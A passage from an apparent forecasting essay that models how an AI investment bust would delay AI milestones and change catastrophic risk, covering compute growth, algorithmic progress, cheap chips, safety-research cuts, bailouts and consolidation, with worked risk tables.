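These dates need revising because they are based on the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now use a doubling time of four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would take about a year and a half to progress from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, instead of two and a half years. It might then reach the one-month milestone before growth in computing power slows, in which case the slowdown would delay it little or not at all. The faster trend is also a problem for the model, which assumes steady growth. If growth in computing power has not sped up by a similar amount,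 something else is now driving part of the progress.

### What would weaken the link

Better algorithms could keep AI improving even if computing power stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of computing power by about 3.5 each year, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 37. If algorithms kept improving at the central rate while computing power stayed the same, the horizon would double every 14 or 15 months, about half as fast as between 2019 and 2025. But in their model, algorithms would also improve more slowly, because developers need computing power for experiments.

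More researchers could apparently make up for only a little of the missing computing power. In a version of the model that includes them, halving the growth of computing power lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That assumes companies keep hiring at the old pace, which they are unlikely to do in a bust.

AI that does AI research could matter much more. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research is limited by computing power, not labour. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement without additional chips. They admit the assumption is contestable. AI systems doing research would also need chips, but a bust would leave plenty for sale. If Amodei is right that AI's help in building its successors explains most of the acceleration since the summer of 2026, the link between spending and progress may already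 be weaker than it was in the 2019–2025 data.

How long a bust delays AI depends on who has the computing power as well as on the total. A company with unsold capacity can use it for research, as in Amodei's example, if somebody covers its losses. A developer with plenty of cash could also buy or rent its failed rivals' chips and end up with more computing power than it had before the bust. The most advanced AI would then be delayed less than the fall in the industry's total spending suggests.

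### What else a bust would change

Besides delaying AI, a bust would affect who builds it and under what pressure.

Cheap chips could let small laboratories, which are harder to regulate, train models they could not have afforded during the boom. Idle chips would also form an overhang of computing power that could be used later, though it would shrink as the chips lost value. If they lost 25% a year, they would keep only 42% of their value after three years.

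Ramzanali expects companies in a bust to cut spending on work that brings in no immediate revenue, including research and development. Safety research could be among the first cuts. Some of it has commercial value, since customers don't want agents that ignore instructions, so companies would probably keep funding that part and cut work on dangers that are still years away. Ramzanali also expects companies to look for new sources of revenue. OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it had other models to sell and investors willing to wait. A developer about to default on its debts would find it much harder to shelve a model.

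Governments might respond to a bust with public money. In the 2008 financial crisis, the American government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities. Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies and wants any relief to bring public benefits, such as a public stake in the firms. He also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud and paying for AI research that companies stop funding. Public money would shorten the delay in AI development. It could make AI safer if governments attached safety conditions, or more dangerous if they mainly wanted to beat a rival country.

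A bust would also leave fewer developers. Of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies started around the dot-com boom, 4,800 had disappeared by mid-2003. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts more of its resources into speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives goes up, so consolidation can make AI safer.

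If a bust leaves each surviving firm with less to spend, AGI comes later in the model, but the effect on conditional risk depends on how many firms are left. More resources per firm raise conditional risk on one side of a critical number of firms and lower it on the other. Below that number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

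| Effect of a bust | Likely effect on total risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrival | Lower, if conditional risk falls with time | Past data support some delay, but the fall in conditional risk is a matter of judgement |
| Cheap chips | Higher | Economic theory predicts forced sales, but who would buy the chips is conjecture |
| Cuts to safety work | Higher | Conjecture |
| Pressure to sell risky products | Higher | Conjecture |
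| State funding | Higher or lower | Governments have rescued other industries, but the effect on AI safety is conjecture |
| Fewer developers | Lower | Many firms failed after the dot-com boom, but the link to risk is theoretical |

### From a cut in spending to a change in risk

Suppose lenders withdraw at the end of 2027, and the five cloud companies halve their capital expenditure to $545 billion a year in 2028 and 2029. Their stock of AI capital stops growing, after growing by about 50% in 2027. Assume also that a dollar buys a third more computing power each year. (This would by itself make existing chips lose a quarter of their value annually, which matches Wachter and Wachter's rate.)

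Without the bust, the stock would keep growing by 50% a year and computing power would double every year, making it four times as large after two years. With the bust, computing power would grow by only a third each year and be 1.8 times as large after two years. If it then resumes doubling every year, it will stay about 14 months behind where it would have been. If research keeps the same share of computing power, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies roughly the same delay for milestones that AI reaches after the bust.

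The delay is longer if investors stay cautious. If the stock grows by only 20% a year from 2030, a milestone that AI would have reached at the start of 2034 comes about three and a half years late.

The next table applies the 14-month delay to the invented timeline from the section on slower-than-expected progress. In this example, the bust comes too late to affect arrivals in 2027, and arrival is equally likely in each year of a given period. The first calculation uses conditional risks of 30%, 20% and 10% for the three periods, and the second uses 20% throughout.

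| Arrival | Probability without bust | Probability with bust | Falling conditional risk: contribution without bust | With bust | Flat conditional risk: contribution without bust | With bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 30% | 18% | 9.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2030–2035 | 30% | 36% | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 2036 or later | 40% | 46% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 19.0% | 17.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

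If conditional risk falls with time, halving investment for two years lowers total risk by 1.8 percentage points. If conditional risk stays constant, total risk remains at 20%, but the risk before 2030 drops from 6% to 3.6%.

These totals leave out the other effects of a bust. If conditional risk falls over time, arrivals after 2027 account for 14.2 of the 17.2 percentage points of total risk. Safety cuts, cheap chips and pressure to sell would cancel the benefit of the delay if they raised the conditional risk of those arrivals by about an eighth, for example from 20% to 22.5%. If conditional risk is flat, the delay has no benefit, and the same increase would raise total risk from 20% to about 22%. Nobody can estimate these side effects that precisely, so even people who are sure that later arrival is safer can't be sure that a bust would make catastrophe less likely.
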